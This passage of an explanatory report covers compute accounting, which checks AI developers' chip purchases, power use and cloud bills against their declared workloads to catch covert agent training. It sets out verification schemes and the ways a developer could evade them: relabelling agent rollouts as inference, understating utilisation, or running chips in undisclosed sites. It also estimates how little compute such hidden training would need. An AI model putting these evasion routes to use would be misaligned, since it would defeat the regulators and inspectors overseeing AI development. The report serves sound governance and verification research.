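# Reconciling Chip Purchases, Energy Use and Cloud Contracts Against Declared AI Workloads

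## Matching chips, power and money to declared workloads

Training and running AI models takes specialised chips, electricity, buildings and money. A company that develops large models therefore leaves evidence with its suppliers, such as records of chip sales, power deliveries and invoices from cloud providers (companies that rent out computers in their data centres). Compute accounting means estimating how much computing capacity, or "compute", a developer had and checking whether its declared uses add up to that amount.

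Suppose a developer tells a regulator that it only serves customers and trains narrow systems that the rules permit, such as a model for predicting the shapes of proteins. Suppose it is also training autonomous agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Its purchases and bills could show that it had more compute than its declared uses would absorb, but not what the extra compute did. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early design for policing large training runs, pointed out that a beneficial model and a criminal one need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data. A gap in the accounts is therefore a reason to ask questions, and how good a reason depends on how well anyone can measure the compute that is accounted for.

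### Units and workloads

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Examples include Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers, and researchers measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP. A GPU-hour is one accelerator available for one hour, whether or not it does useful work.

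Chips differ so much in speed that raw GPU-hours are a poor measure of a mixed fleet's total compute. The usual remedy is to express every chip as a number of Nvidia H100s. The research group Epoch AI does this by dividing a chip's theoretical peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is 1,979 teraFLOP (trillion FLOP) per second. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an Amazon Trainium2 runs at 1,299 teraFLOP per second and so counts as about 0.66 H100-equivalents (H100e), while an Nvidia GB200 counts as 2.53. A thousand GB200s available for an hour supply 2,530 H100e-hours. Real workloads reach only part of the peak speed, a share called utilisation.

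Pretraining is the long first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text and other data from a very large collection. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt (called a rollout), and the training software adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that the stages differ in how much capability they add per unit of compute. A total in FLOP is therefore only a rough guide to how much capability a developer gained.

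Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, for customers or for the developer itself. Rollouts overlap with both inference and training, because generating them is mechanically inference but its purpose is to train the model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for regular public reports on compute, classifies rollouts as internal inference. Under that convention, a developer training agents could truthfully report much of the work as inference.

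### The balance

The whole exercise rests on one line of arithmetic:

available compute = declared training + declared inference + slack + residual

Slack is compute that is legitimately idle, wasted or hard to attribute. The residual is what remains after subtracting the other terms.

Take a developer with 10,000 H100e over 1,000 hours, which is about six weeks. It has 10 million H100e-hours available. It declares 4 million for training and 3 million for inference, and the analyst allows 2 million for slack. That leaves a residual of 1 million H100e-hours, equal to 1,000 H100s running for the whole six weeks. At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform

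1,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The analyst calculates the residual by subtraction rather than measuring it directly, so it includes every error in the other terms. In this example, the residual would be zero if the developer actually had 9,000 H100e, and would double if it had 11,000.

The allowance for slack is partly a matter of judgement. In their illustrative disclosure for an imaginary AI company, Dean and Larsen put idle compute at 7%, counting spare machines kept ready, downtime and new racks not yet in use. Slack as defined here also includes failed work and hours that nobody can assign to a project. For the largest developers, even a small percentage is a lot of computing. According to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure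 in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. A residual of one tenth, as in the example, would be worth roughly $1 billion for that quarter.

### A false account, or missing chips

A developer can hide agent training from this arithmetic in two ways. It can misreport how it uses known chips, for example by listing a million hours of agent training as customer inference. Or it can leave chips out of the account, for example by running another 1,000 H100e in a building it never disclosed. If the analyst has only the developer's own figures, the equation balances in both cases, and a developer that cheats carefully would aim for a residual of zero.

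Each deception therefore requires different evidence. To catch a false account, an investigator needs an independent check on the declared uses, such as whether revenue matches the claimed volume of customer inference. Finding missing chips requires an independent check on capacity, using sales records, electricity use or leases.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the problem more finely. In the paper, a "Prover" is a company or government that wants others to believe it has kept the rules, and a "Verifier" checks whether it has. The Prover declares which large clusters of AI chips it owns and how it uses them. The Verifier then has four subgoals.

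| Subgoal | What the Verifier must establish | How a developer might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | The declared uses really took place as declared | It lists agent rollouts as customer inference |
| 1.B | The declared uses obey the rules | It openly declares a "narrow" model and hopes nobody notices the forbidden tasks in its training data |
| 2.A | Declared clusters have no undeclared large-scale uses | It leaves a training run out of the log and books the hours as idle |
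| 2.B | No undeclared large clusters exist | It puts chips in an unlisted building, or scatters them over many small sites |

Subgoal 1.A or 2.A fails if the account of known chips is false, and 2.B fails if chips are missing. Comparing totals cannot achieve subgoal 1.B, which requires someone to examine the model, the data or the code.

A developer could defeat 1.A and 2.A together by understating its utilisation. In the example, the 4 million H100e-hours of declared training come to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. If the developer actually reached 50%, the same run would need only 3.2 million hours, and the other 800,000 could go to undeclared work without leaving a residual. Baker and colleagues list estimating a workload's best achievable utilisation as an open research problem in verification.

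They also argue that a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest subgoal, since a rational cheat will pick the violation least likely to be discovered. If the Verifier has a 90% chance of catching a misdescribed workload and a 20% chance of finding a hidden cluster, its chance of catching a rational cheat is close to 20%. This rule of thumb fails if the Prover splits the violation, misdescribing some hours in known data centres and running others in hidden ones. For that case they suggest a buffer, such as halving the size at which each check applies.

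Baker and colleagues consider only "large-scale" use, which they define as thousands of high-end chips over several months. The worked example, with 1,000 H100s running for six weeks, would fall below that threshold.

They count compute rather than electricity or algorithms because electricity has too many other uses, and stored data and algorithms take up too little physical space for an inspector to find. They use power only as evidence about chips. Their six main layers of verification are security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. They treat satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements.

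### Who does the counting

How far anyone can get with the equation depends mostly on access, and three sorts of people might attempt it.

An outside analyst can use Epoch AI's public estimates, which separately cover the AI chips that manufacturers have sold, the chips that each company owns and, since September 2026, the compute that each of five leading developers uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes the usage estimates. The distinction between owning and using chips matters because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so a list of chip owners would largely miss them. A published number of megawatts may refer to IT power, which is the draw of the computing equipment alone, or to the power of the whole site, including cooling. The ratio of site power to IT power is the power usage effectiveness (PUE), which Epoch AI allows to range from 1.1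 to 1.7. Sales figures can include chips that are not yet running. Epoch AI puts the deployment lag, the time between a chip's sale and its first use in a data centre, at half a quarter to two quarters.

Outsiders had very little declared data on AI workloads until Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. The filing breaks down a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of the year. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, calculates that most of it went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. The breakdown is in dollars, and the results for 2026 are unaudited. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, note that Anthropic did not report how many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) it handled for customers, how much of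 its contracted capacity had been delivered or used, or what it paid each cloud provider. Without those numbers, an outsider can't confidently convert the dollars into GPU-hours.

An auditor with access to the developer's books is in a much better position. Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, the developer logs every job in GPU-hours, along with the chip type, time window and user. The developer also links research jobs to their code and datasets, and records whether the outputs of inference jobs feed back into training. With this log, the auditor can pick a large block of "customer inference" and ask the developer to show who the customers are. However, the auditor can't use the log to detect a cluster that was never entered in it.

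*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December that leading AI companies had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. But auditors can monitor model safety without adding up GPU-hours, and those hired to do so may have no right to see the records needed to count them.

A treaty inspector faces a harder opponent than a company's auditor does, because a state can order its companies to lie and use its intelligence services to help them. The inspector may also see less, because no government wants a rival reading its developers' code. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper on agreements between rival states, proposes a way round this limit that engineers could fit quickly to existing data centres. Network taps would capture evidence of the workloads that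 ran. The inspected side would keep the evidence and hand over only signed hashes, short digital fingerprints that commit it to the record without revealing the contents. The inspector could later demand a random sample of the originals, which would go into a secure environment that both sides trust. That environment would release only an answer in an agreed format.

Opinions differ on how soon any of this could work. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things verifiers could check now or soon. That looks optimistic for allocation. Baker and colleagues expect the chip-based and sensor-based methods to remain open to circumvention until research has made substantial progress. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause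 training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

### From chip logs to compute reports

Shavit's 2023 design covered only training. Each chip's firmware, its built-in low-level software, would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions. An inspector would sample some chips and test whether retraining from the transcript would have produced the saved weights. Chip-producing countries would track chips through the supply chain so that no owner could secretly stockpile chips and understate its total.

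This scheme could cover agent training. Shavit listed the fraction of training steps that used reinforcement learning among the properties an inspector could establish, and one of his sample rules would cap the performance of models that had received more than a set amount of reinforcement learning on writing code. The scheme's weakness was that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Shavit accepted that these chips set a minimum size for the training runs his system could detect.

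In 2025, Baker and colleagues widened the problem to cover large-scale inference and even non-AI work in AI data centres. If agent training consists largely of rollouts, a check on training runs alone would miss much of it.

Developers began to publish their own figures in 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company allocates compute and a plan to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports an estimate from that analysis that safety work took about 6% of research compute in the week of 13–20 July. To use a percentage like this for reconciliation, one also needs the total compute, in GPU-hours or a unit that can be converted to them.

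The November proposals would supply the total. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) called on developers to report regularly how they divide their compute and to let outside auditors check the reports, an arrangement abbreviated to VCAD. The auditors would face the same two problems, a false account and missing chips, because they would have to establish that the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation and that no other compute is hidden. Lifland argues that the reports are needed because a developer can evade almost any restriction on AI development by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. Even a rule that isn't about compute, such as a mandatory delay before a company uses a new model internally, therefore requires an account of the company's chips.

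A week later Dean and Larsen turned the idea into a procedure. The developer logs its jobs, converts the hours to a common unit, separates research that advances capabilities from other research, estimates idle time and publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks. They want to use these reports to slow AI development by capping the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. In their example of a company under no cap, that research takes 64% of compute and serving customers takes 19%. A cap would give developers a strong motive to relabel capabilities research as something else, and Dean and Larsen argue that their baseline method would not be robust enough under that pressure.

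## How much compute covert agent training would need

How worrying a residual of 1 million H100e-hours is depends on what a developer could train with it, and it would allow a good deal of agent training. Published reinforcement-learning runs range from under 100 to 100,000 GPU-hours, and a fleet the size of OpenAI's could have fully trained most of Anthropic's 2026 models in less than two days each.

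### Inside a training run

A model learning to repair software, for example, receives a task such as a bug report and the faulty code. It makes several separate attempts at the task, called rollouts, and writes each one token by token. Whenever it writes a command, such as one that runs the program, another computer executes the command and returns the output, which the model reads before continuing. This can happen many times in one rollout. A grader then scores the finished attempt. The grader can be a program that runs a set of tests on the code, but for work that is harder to check, it is often another model.

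Finally, the training software updates the weights. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek on a model trained to reason at length, describes a common method. The software compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If 4 of 16 attempts pass the tests and score 1, and the rest score 0, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update makes attempts like the successes more likely and attempts like the failures less likely. The new weights then go back to the chips that generate text, and the loop starts again. If the model always or never solves a task, every attempt has an advantage of zero, so those rollouts waste compute.

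As a rule of thumb, generating a token takes about 2 FLOP for each parameter (weight) in the model, one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes about 6 FLOP per parameter, because working out how each parameter should change takes another 4. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count towards the total. DeepSeek-V3, from which DeepSeek built R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token.

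Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 million rollouts of 50,000 tokens each, or 5 × 10¹¹ tokens in total.

generation: 2 × 10¹¹ × (5 × 10¹¹) = 1 × 10²³ FLOP

training: 6 × 10¹¹ × (5 × 10¹¹) = 3 × 10²³ FLOP

The total is 4 × 10²³ FLOP. An H100 peaks at 989 teraFLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common precision for training, which is half its 8-bit peak. At 40% utilisation it performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so the run would take about 280,000 H100-hours.

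This total leaves out some of the compute that training would need. The model has to process whatever its tools return, and in long rollouts it does extra arithmetic to relate each new token to the earlier ones. DeepSeek's software also runs finished rollouts through a reference copy of the model, which adds roughly another 2 FLOP per parameter for each token.

### Chips that wait

A bigger problem with the 280,000-hour figure is that chips run far below 40% utilisation while generating text. A model generates one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch weights from memory for each one, so its arithmetic units are idle most of the time. Training is faster because the chip can process all the tokens of a finished rollout together.

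*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard set-up of 80 chips, of which 64 generated rollouts and 16 did the training. By the rule of thumb, generation is a quarter of the arithmetic, yet it took four fifths of the chips. If the training chips used every token once, each did about 12 times as much arithmetic as each generating chip.

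With the same split, the example run would need about 210,000 H100-hours for training and 840,000 for generation, or just over 1 million in all. That would use up the entire 1 million H100e-hour residual. The split comes from a small model solving maths problems, so it is only a guide for a large agent.

Another figure from Khatri and colleagues suggests even lower efficiency. Most of their runs completed the first 1,000 or so updates, with 768 rollouts per update, in about 1,500 GPU-hours. Even if every rollout had reached the limit of roughly 14,000 tokens, the total would be about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 5% of what those chips could have done in that time at their 16-bit peak. The example run, at 1 million GPU-hours, averages 11%.

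Training agents makes the waiting worse because their rollouts vary a lot in length. Fixing a bug might take three commands or two hundred. If the trainers need a complete batch and the slowest rollout takes an hour while most take ten minutes, many of the chips generating rollouts sit idle for fifty minutes. Tools also add delays. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that running code and checking answers needs no GPU but takes a long time, so DeepSeek's software schedules this work alongside generation. DeepSeek still held back from large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because the evaluations took too long.

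The third cause of idle chips is a mismatch in speed between the generators and the trainers. If rollouts grow longer as the model improves, the trainers run out of rollouts to train on, and if the trainers are too slow, finished rollouts pile up and go stale. Khatri and colleagues compared two ways of handling this. In one, the generators produce a batch and the trainers work through it. In the other, rollouts flow continuously, the trainers send out new weights after every update, and the generators switch to them in the middle of an answer. The trainers pause only if they get more than a set number of updates ahead of the generators, and a limit of eight worked best. Both methods reached about the same final performance, but the continuous one used less compute because fewer chips sat idle.

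This waiting helps an investigator who counts chip-hours, because the developer has to account for the idle chips as well as the busy ones.

### Published runs

The smallest agent training runs need very little compute. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) covers 132 runs that compared ways of training agents on four benchmarks, each on eight H800s (a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, with the same arithmetic speed). Together they took 12,124 GPU-hours, or about 92 per run, and an eighth of the total was used to test the models during training. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) describes six runs, with different settings, of a larger agent, a coding model with 32 billion parameters. Each run used 256 H100s for about 16 hours, or roughly 4,100 GPU-hours.

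DeepSeek's runs were larger, but they trained the model to reason, not to act as an agent, and R1 could not use tools such as search engines. The company used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, a version made by reinforcement learning alone, and for another 80 hours to train R1. Preparing data took 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is about 147,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $295,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

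The largest run in the study by Khatri and colleagues took 100,000 hours on Nvidia GB200s, equal to 253,000 H100e-hours, to train a model with only 8 billion parameters on maths. They found that performance on held-out problems followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here R is the share of problems solved after using compute C, R₀ is the starting share, A is the ceiling R approaches, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain. For their best recipe B was about 2, so a developer hiding a run could stop at three times C_mid and still get 90% of the possible gain.

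The last column of the table gives the time each run would take on 1.743 million H100e. This is Epoch AI's central estimate of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, based on disclosed electrical power.

| Run | Model trained | Chip time | Time on 1.743 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| *More Methods, Better Agents?* (average run) | Small agents | 92 H800-hours | 0.2 seconds |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* (one run) | Coding agent, 32 billion parameters | 4,100 H100-hours | 8 seconds |
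| R1-Zero, in *DeepSeek-R1* | Reasoning model, 37 billion active parameters | 101,000 H800-hours | 3.5 minutes |
| Khatri and colleagues (largest run) | Maths model, 8 billion parameters | 253,000 H100e-hours | 9 minutes |
| Worked example above | Agent, 100 billion active parameters | 1.05 million H100-hours | 36 minutes |

None of these would count as "large-scale" use by Baker and colleagues' definition.

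The leading American companies train at a larger scale and disclose less about it. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4 in 2025. Nobody can convert these ratios into GPU-hours without knowing how much compute each company used for the earlier model.

Reinforcement learning appears to have caught up quickly with pretraining in compute use. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took only 3.75% as much compute as the pretraining of its base model. A tenfold increase on the same base would bring that to 37.5%, and a second would bring it to 375%.

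### The 10²⁶ disclosure

Much better evidence about the frontier came on 4 December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record on a measure of how well models predict text after pretraining. His post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), was a reply to OpenAI's proposal that developers pace themselves by this measure. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the post also disclosed that Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records.

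The figure seems to cover reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to a clarification from Twitter relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. If so, 10²⁶ is an upper limit on any reinforcement-learning run inside those models, and the run could be much smaller. The figure also applies only to "most" models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models used more, and probably Opus 5.5 too.

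Converting the limit into chips takes two divisions:

10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (3.96 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 8,000 H100-years

8,000 ÷ 1,743,000 ≈ 0.46%

A fleet of OpenAI's size could do all the computation for such a model with 0.46% of one year's output, or about 40 hours at full capacity. A developer could instead spread the work over three months using 32,000 H100s, or 1.8% of the fleet.

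The 40% utilization assumed in this calculation is reasonable for pretraining. DeepSeek pretrained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of thumb. The 3.75% ratio implies about 2.7 million GPU-hours of pretraining, so each chip averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or 35% of its 16-bit peak. For reinforcement learning, 5% or 10% would fit the evidence better.

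| What changes | H100-years | Share of the fleet's year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (10²⁶ FLOP at 40% of 16-bit peak) | 8,000 | 0.46% |
| The developer trains in 8-bit arithmetic, at 40% of that peak | 4,000 | 0.23% |
| Utilisation is 10% | 32,000 | 1.8% |
| Utilisation is 5% | 64,000 | 3.7% |
| The fleet is 1.251 million H100e, the low end of Epoch AI's 90% interval | 8,000 | 0.64% |
| The fleet is 2.185 million H100e, the high end | 8,000 | 0.37% |
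| The model takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 24,000 | 1.4% |
| Only a tenth of the 10²⁶ is hidden reinforcement learning, at 10% utilisation | 3,200 | 0.18% |

The share depends far more on utilisation than on the uncertainty about the fleet. The choice of fleet also matters a little, because the calculation combines Anthropic's models with OpenAI's chips. If we instead use Epoch AI's central estimate of 1.19 million H100e for Anthropic's fleet, the share is 0.67%.

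The table also assumes that every chip, like the H100, is twice as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as at 16-bit. Nesov puts the ratio at 4.4 for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. Because H100e is based on 8-bit speed, a fleet of Rubins would have less than half the 16-bit capacity that its H100e total suggests, and a 16-bit run would take up a correspondingly larger share of the fleet.

Whether 8,000 H100-years is a lot depends on how the developer plans to hide it. Running 32,000 H100s in an unlisted building for three months would require a big construction project. Relabelling under 2% of the work on already known chips would require only a false log entry.

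### What makes the target smaller

A covert developer can pretrain a general model, declare all of that training, and hide only the reinforcement learning that turns the model into an agent. The gains from that stage can be large. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had better pretraining results than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The test set-ups differed, and the comparison gives no compute figures for the later training. Still, it shows that a record of pretraining can miss a good part of what a model has learned to do.

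A stronger base model also makes the hidden part cheaper. Khatri and colleagues trained a larger model by the same recipe, and it overtook their 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. (They measured both in GPU-hours, so the extra cost of running the larger model is already in the comparison.)

Better algorithms further reduce the compute that covert training would need. Radar Digital reports that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress for the low training totals. Nesov guesses that methods which became available in 2026 make pretraining about three times as efficient. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025. If both rates held for a year, training a model as capable as today's would take a third of the compute, from a fleet four times the size, and its share of the fleet's compute would fall from 0.46% to about 0.04%.

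That projection applies only to a fixed level of capability. Developers have tended to use efficiency gains to train more ambitious models, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the growth of the largest training runs at four to five times a year, though with little data on closed models since early 2025. No single efficiency multiplier applies to every run, because many algorithmic improvements help large runs much more than small ones, as Davidson explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). In his invented example, a technique makes training 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP but only 1.1 times at 10²⁰. A gain measured on a frontier model may therefore do less for a covert run a thousandth of the size.

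backslashN thinks the disclosure is really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Plan A, one such proposal, would force developers to publish their algorithmic advances, on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models take less compute than the planners thought, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Nesov's reply is that it depends on where the dangerous capabilities begin. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and training is now three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶. That is a fair defence against small hidden clusters, but it does not help with a large developer that misreports its own chips.

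### What makes it larger

Training projects usually need compute for experiments as well as for the final run. Khatri and colleagues used a total of more than 400,000 GPU-hours, of which their 100,000-hour run was at most a quarter. They tested individual design choices in runs of about 4,000 hours, then removed the components of the finished recipe one at a time in runs of 16,000 hours. DeepSeek tried its method on a smaller model before it trained R1. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If a covert agent project had the same proportions as the study by Khatri and colleagues, it would use 4 million H100-hours in total, including the example run of 1 million.

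But a developer could do much of that experimental work in the open, on permitted tasks. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the first half of the 100,000-hour run, and the second half followed it closely. They also trained one model on maths and code together and found that both skills followed the same kind of curve. A developer that had worked out its recipe on permitted maths problems would have less left to test in secret, though how much less is uncertain because Khatri and colleagues left agents and multi-turn tasks to future work. A recipe that worked on maths could easily fail with long rollouts and slow tools, and the developer would then have to hide the failed runs as well.

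## Counting chips from sales and shipment records

To find out whether a developer has compute to spare for hidden agent training, an analyst first needs to know how many chips it is running. One route starts with the companies that sell the chips, because most of them publish their revenue every quarter:

chips sold = revenue from AI chips ÷ average price

chips owned = chips sold × the buyer's share

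chips running = chips owned × the share already in use

If the developer is a division of a larger company, the analyst must also estimate what share of the company's running chips the division gets. Epoch AI does all of this publicly, and every step adds some error. The first step relies on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* dataset, in which the upper bound of a typical 90% interval is about twice the lower bound.

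### Revenue and price

Nvidia splits its data-centre revenue into networking equipment and "compute", which is mostly chips and servers. Compute brought in $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. To estimate how many chips Nvidia sold, Epoch AI subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services and allocates the rest among chip models, using what Nvidia's executives told investors each quarter. It then divides each model's revenue by its price.

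Nvidia doesn't publish those prices. Reported H100 prices range from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because it is often unclear whether a figure covers a bare chip or its share of a complete server. In one breakdown, an eight-chip H100 server cost 38% more than the chips inside it. Other manufacturers assemble most servers, so only part of that premium reaches Nvidia, and outsiders don't know exactly how much. For 2025, Epoch AI uses $22,000 to $30,000 per chip for Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100 and the similar H200). At those prices, $10 billion of revenue would represent 333,000 to 455,000 chips.

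Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare check on Epoch AI's model when he said that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million Hoppers and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. The model's estimates were 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The two errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips, but Blackwells are much faster, so the model's total in H100e is about 7% below Huang's.

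That is a good result for an estimate built from press reports, but the Hopper comparison is a weaker test than it appears. After Epoch AI (2026) fixed a bug that had made its Hopper count too low, the count exceeded Nvidia's disclosure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions to bring it down. The Blackwell estimate, which is 15% too low, is probably a better guide to how far off the method can be.

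### Chips with no market price

Google designs its own TPUs, and a company called Broadcom arranges their manufacture and sells them to Google. Broadcom made about $20 billion from AI chips and networking in 2025. Epoch AI attributes about $13 billion of that to custom chips and roughly $12 billion to Google. To get a price, it adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then allows for Broadcom's profit:

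price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,000 at a 50% margin and about $2,860 at a 65% margin. Epoch AI considers any margin in that range plausible, so the same spending could buy 43% more chips at the lowest margin than at the highest. Epoch AI's central price estimate for the v7, the newest TPU in the data, is $12,000. A semiconductor research firm estimated $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same spending.

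The mix of chip models matters even more than the price. In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its TPU estimates, mainly because experts had told it that Google switches production to new models faster than it had assumed. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5%, but raised their estimated total computing power by 36%.

Amazon develops its Trainium chips in-house, so Epoch AI had no vendor revenue to base a count on. It first estimated about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, using its estimates for two large Amazon sites and a guess at their share of the total. Amazon then told investors that it had 1.4 million, and Epoch AI cut its estimate by 44%.

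An analyst can also check sales figures against manufacturing data, since nobody can sell more chips than the factories produce. Epoch AI has a separate dataset that estimates how much of the world's advanced chip-making capacity Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon each used in every quarter of 2024 and 2025.

### From sales to owners

Nvidia often sells to server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, which build the chips into machines and sell those on, so a list of its direct customers is a poor guide to who ends up with the chips. Nvidia uses purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data to estimate who the final buyers are. It has repeatedly told investors that the largest cloud companies account for about half of its data-centre revenue.

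To divide that half among companies, Epoch AI combines analysts' estimates with each company's capital spending. For 2025 it gives Microsoft about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Meta 13%, and Amazon and Google 9% each. It then corrects for bulk discounts. If the big buyers make up a share h of the market and pay a fraction d less than everyone else, their share of revenue understates their share of chips by a factor of

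(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

If h is one half and d is between 5% and 10%, they get 3% to 6% more chips than their spending suggests. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the shares.

Custom chips used to be easier to assign, because Google kept every TPU and rented some of them out. That changed when Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs in late 2025 and early 2026. Broadcom's target for 2026 is one gigawatt of them, which Epoch AI estimates is about 600,000 chips. An analyst who still assigned every TPU to Google would attribute those chips to the wrong developer.

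Rented chips cause a similar problem, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns them to the cloud company that owns them. If a small cloud company resells its chips or smuggles them abroad, the vendor's accounts don't change.

Chips also break or wear out, and Epoch AI doesn't subtract those that do. This has made little difference so far because fleets have grown so fast. Epoch AI's central estimate of Google's fleet went from 1.36 million H100e at the end of 2024 to 4.98 million a year later. If Google had scrapped a tenth of the older fleet during 2025, subtracting those chips would lower the later total by less than 3%. The error will matter more if growth slows and old chips make up more of the stock.

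### From delivery to use

A vendor books the revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer. If that customer is a server maker, the chip still has to go into a server, travel to a data centre and be installed there. To allow for this deployment lag, Epoch AI compares the current fleet with the fleet at an earlier date:

share running = fleet one lag ago ÷ fleet now

A given lag matters more the faster a fleet grows. Google's fleet grew by about 38% a quarter in 2025. At that steady rate, 85% of its chips would be running if the lag was half a quarter, 72% if it was one quarter, and 52% if it was two. In a fleet growing by 20% a year, more than 95% would be running with a one-quarter lag. Epoch AI estimates that vendors had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, of which 16 million were running if the lag was one quarter and 12 million if it was two.

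There is little direct evidence about how long the lag is. The best comes from CoreWeave, a large company that rents out AI chips, which disclosed in May 2025 that it took about three months to go from delivery through installation to first revenue. Epoch AI believes the time had fallen to "within weeks" by the end of that year, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. According to the transcript in MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026), the chief executive, Mike Intrator, was describing how quickly CoreWeave had handed over servers after getting access to the data centre. A chip that arrived before the building was ready would have waited longer. CoreWeave also ended 2025 with $9.4 billion of infrastructure not yet in service, equal to nearly two thirds of its capital spending for the year, though not all of that infrastructure was chips.

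The lag can also increase across a whole industry at once. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 for months after cloud companies had received the servers. An analyst using the normal lag would have credited those companies with compute they couldn't use, and the shortfall would have looked like a residual. A dishonest developer could also have plausibly claimed that its racks were still being fixed, because that was true of so many other companies.

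Using a single lag for every chip introduces another error. Epoch AI imagines a case in which two thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and the rest start work almost immediately. If such a fleet grew from 1 million to 3 million chips over the year, a uniform one-year lag would imply that 1 million were running, when the true number would be about 1.67 million.

### The estimate for Google DeepMind

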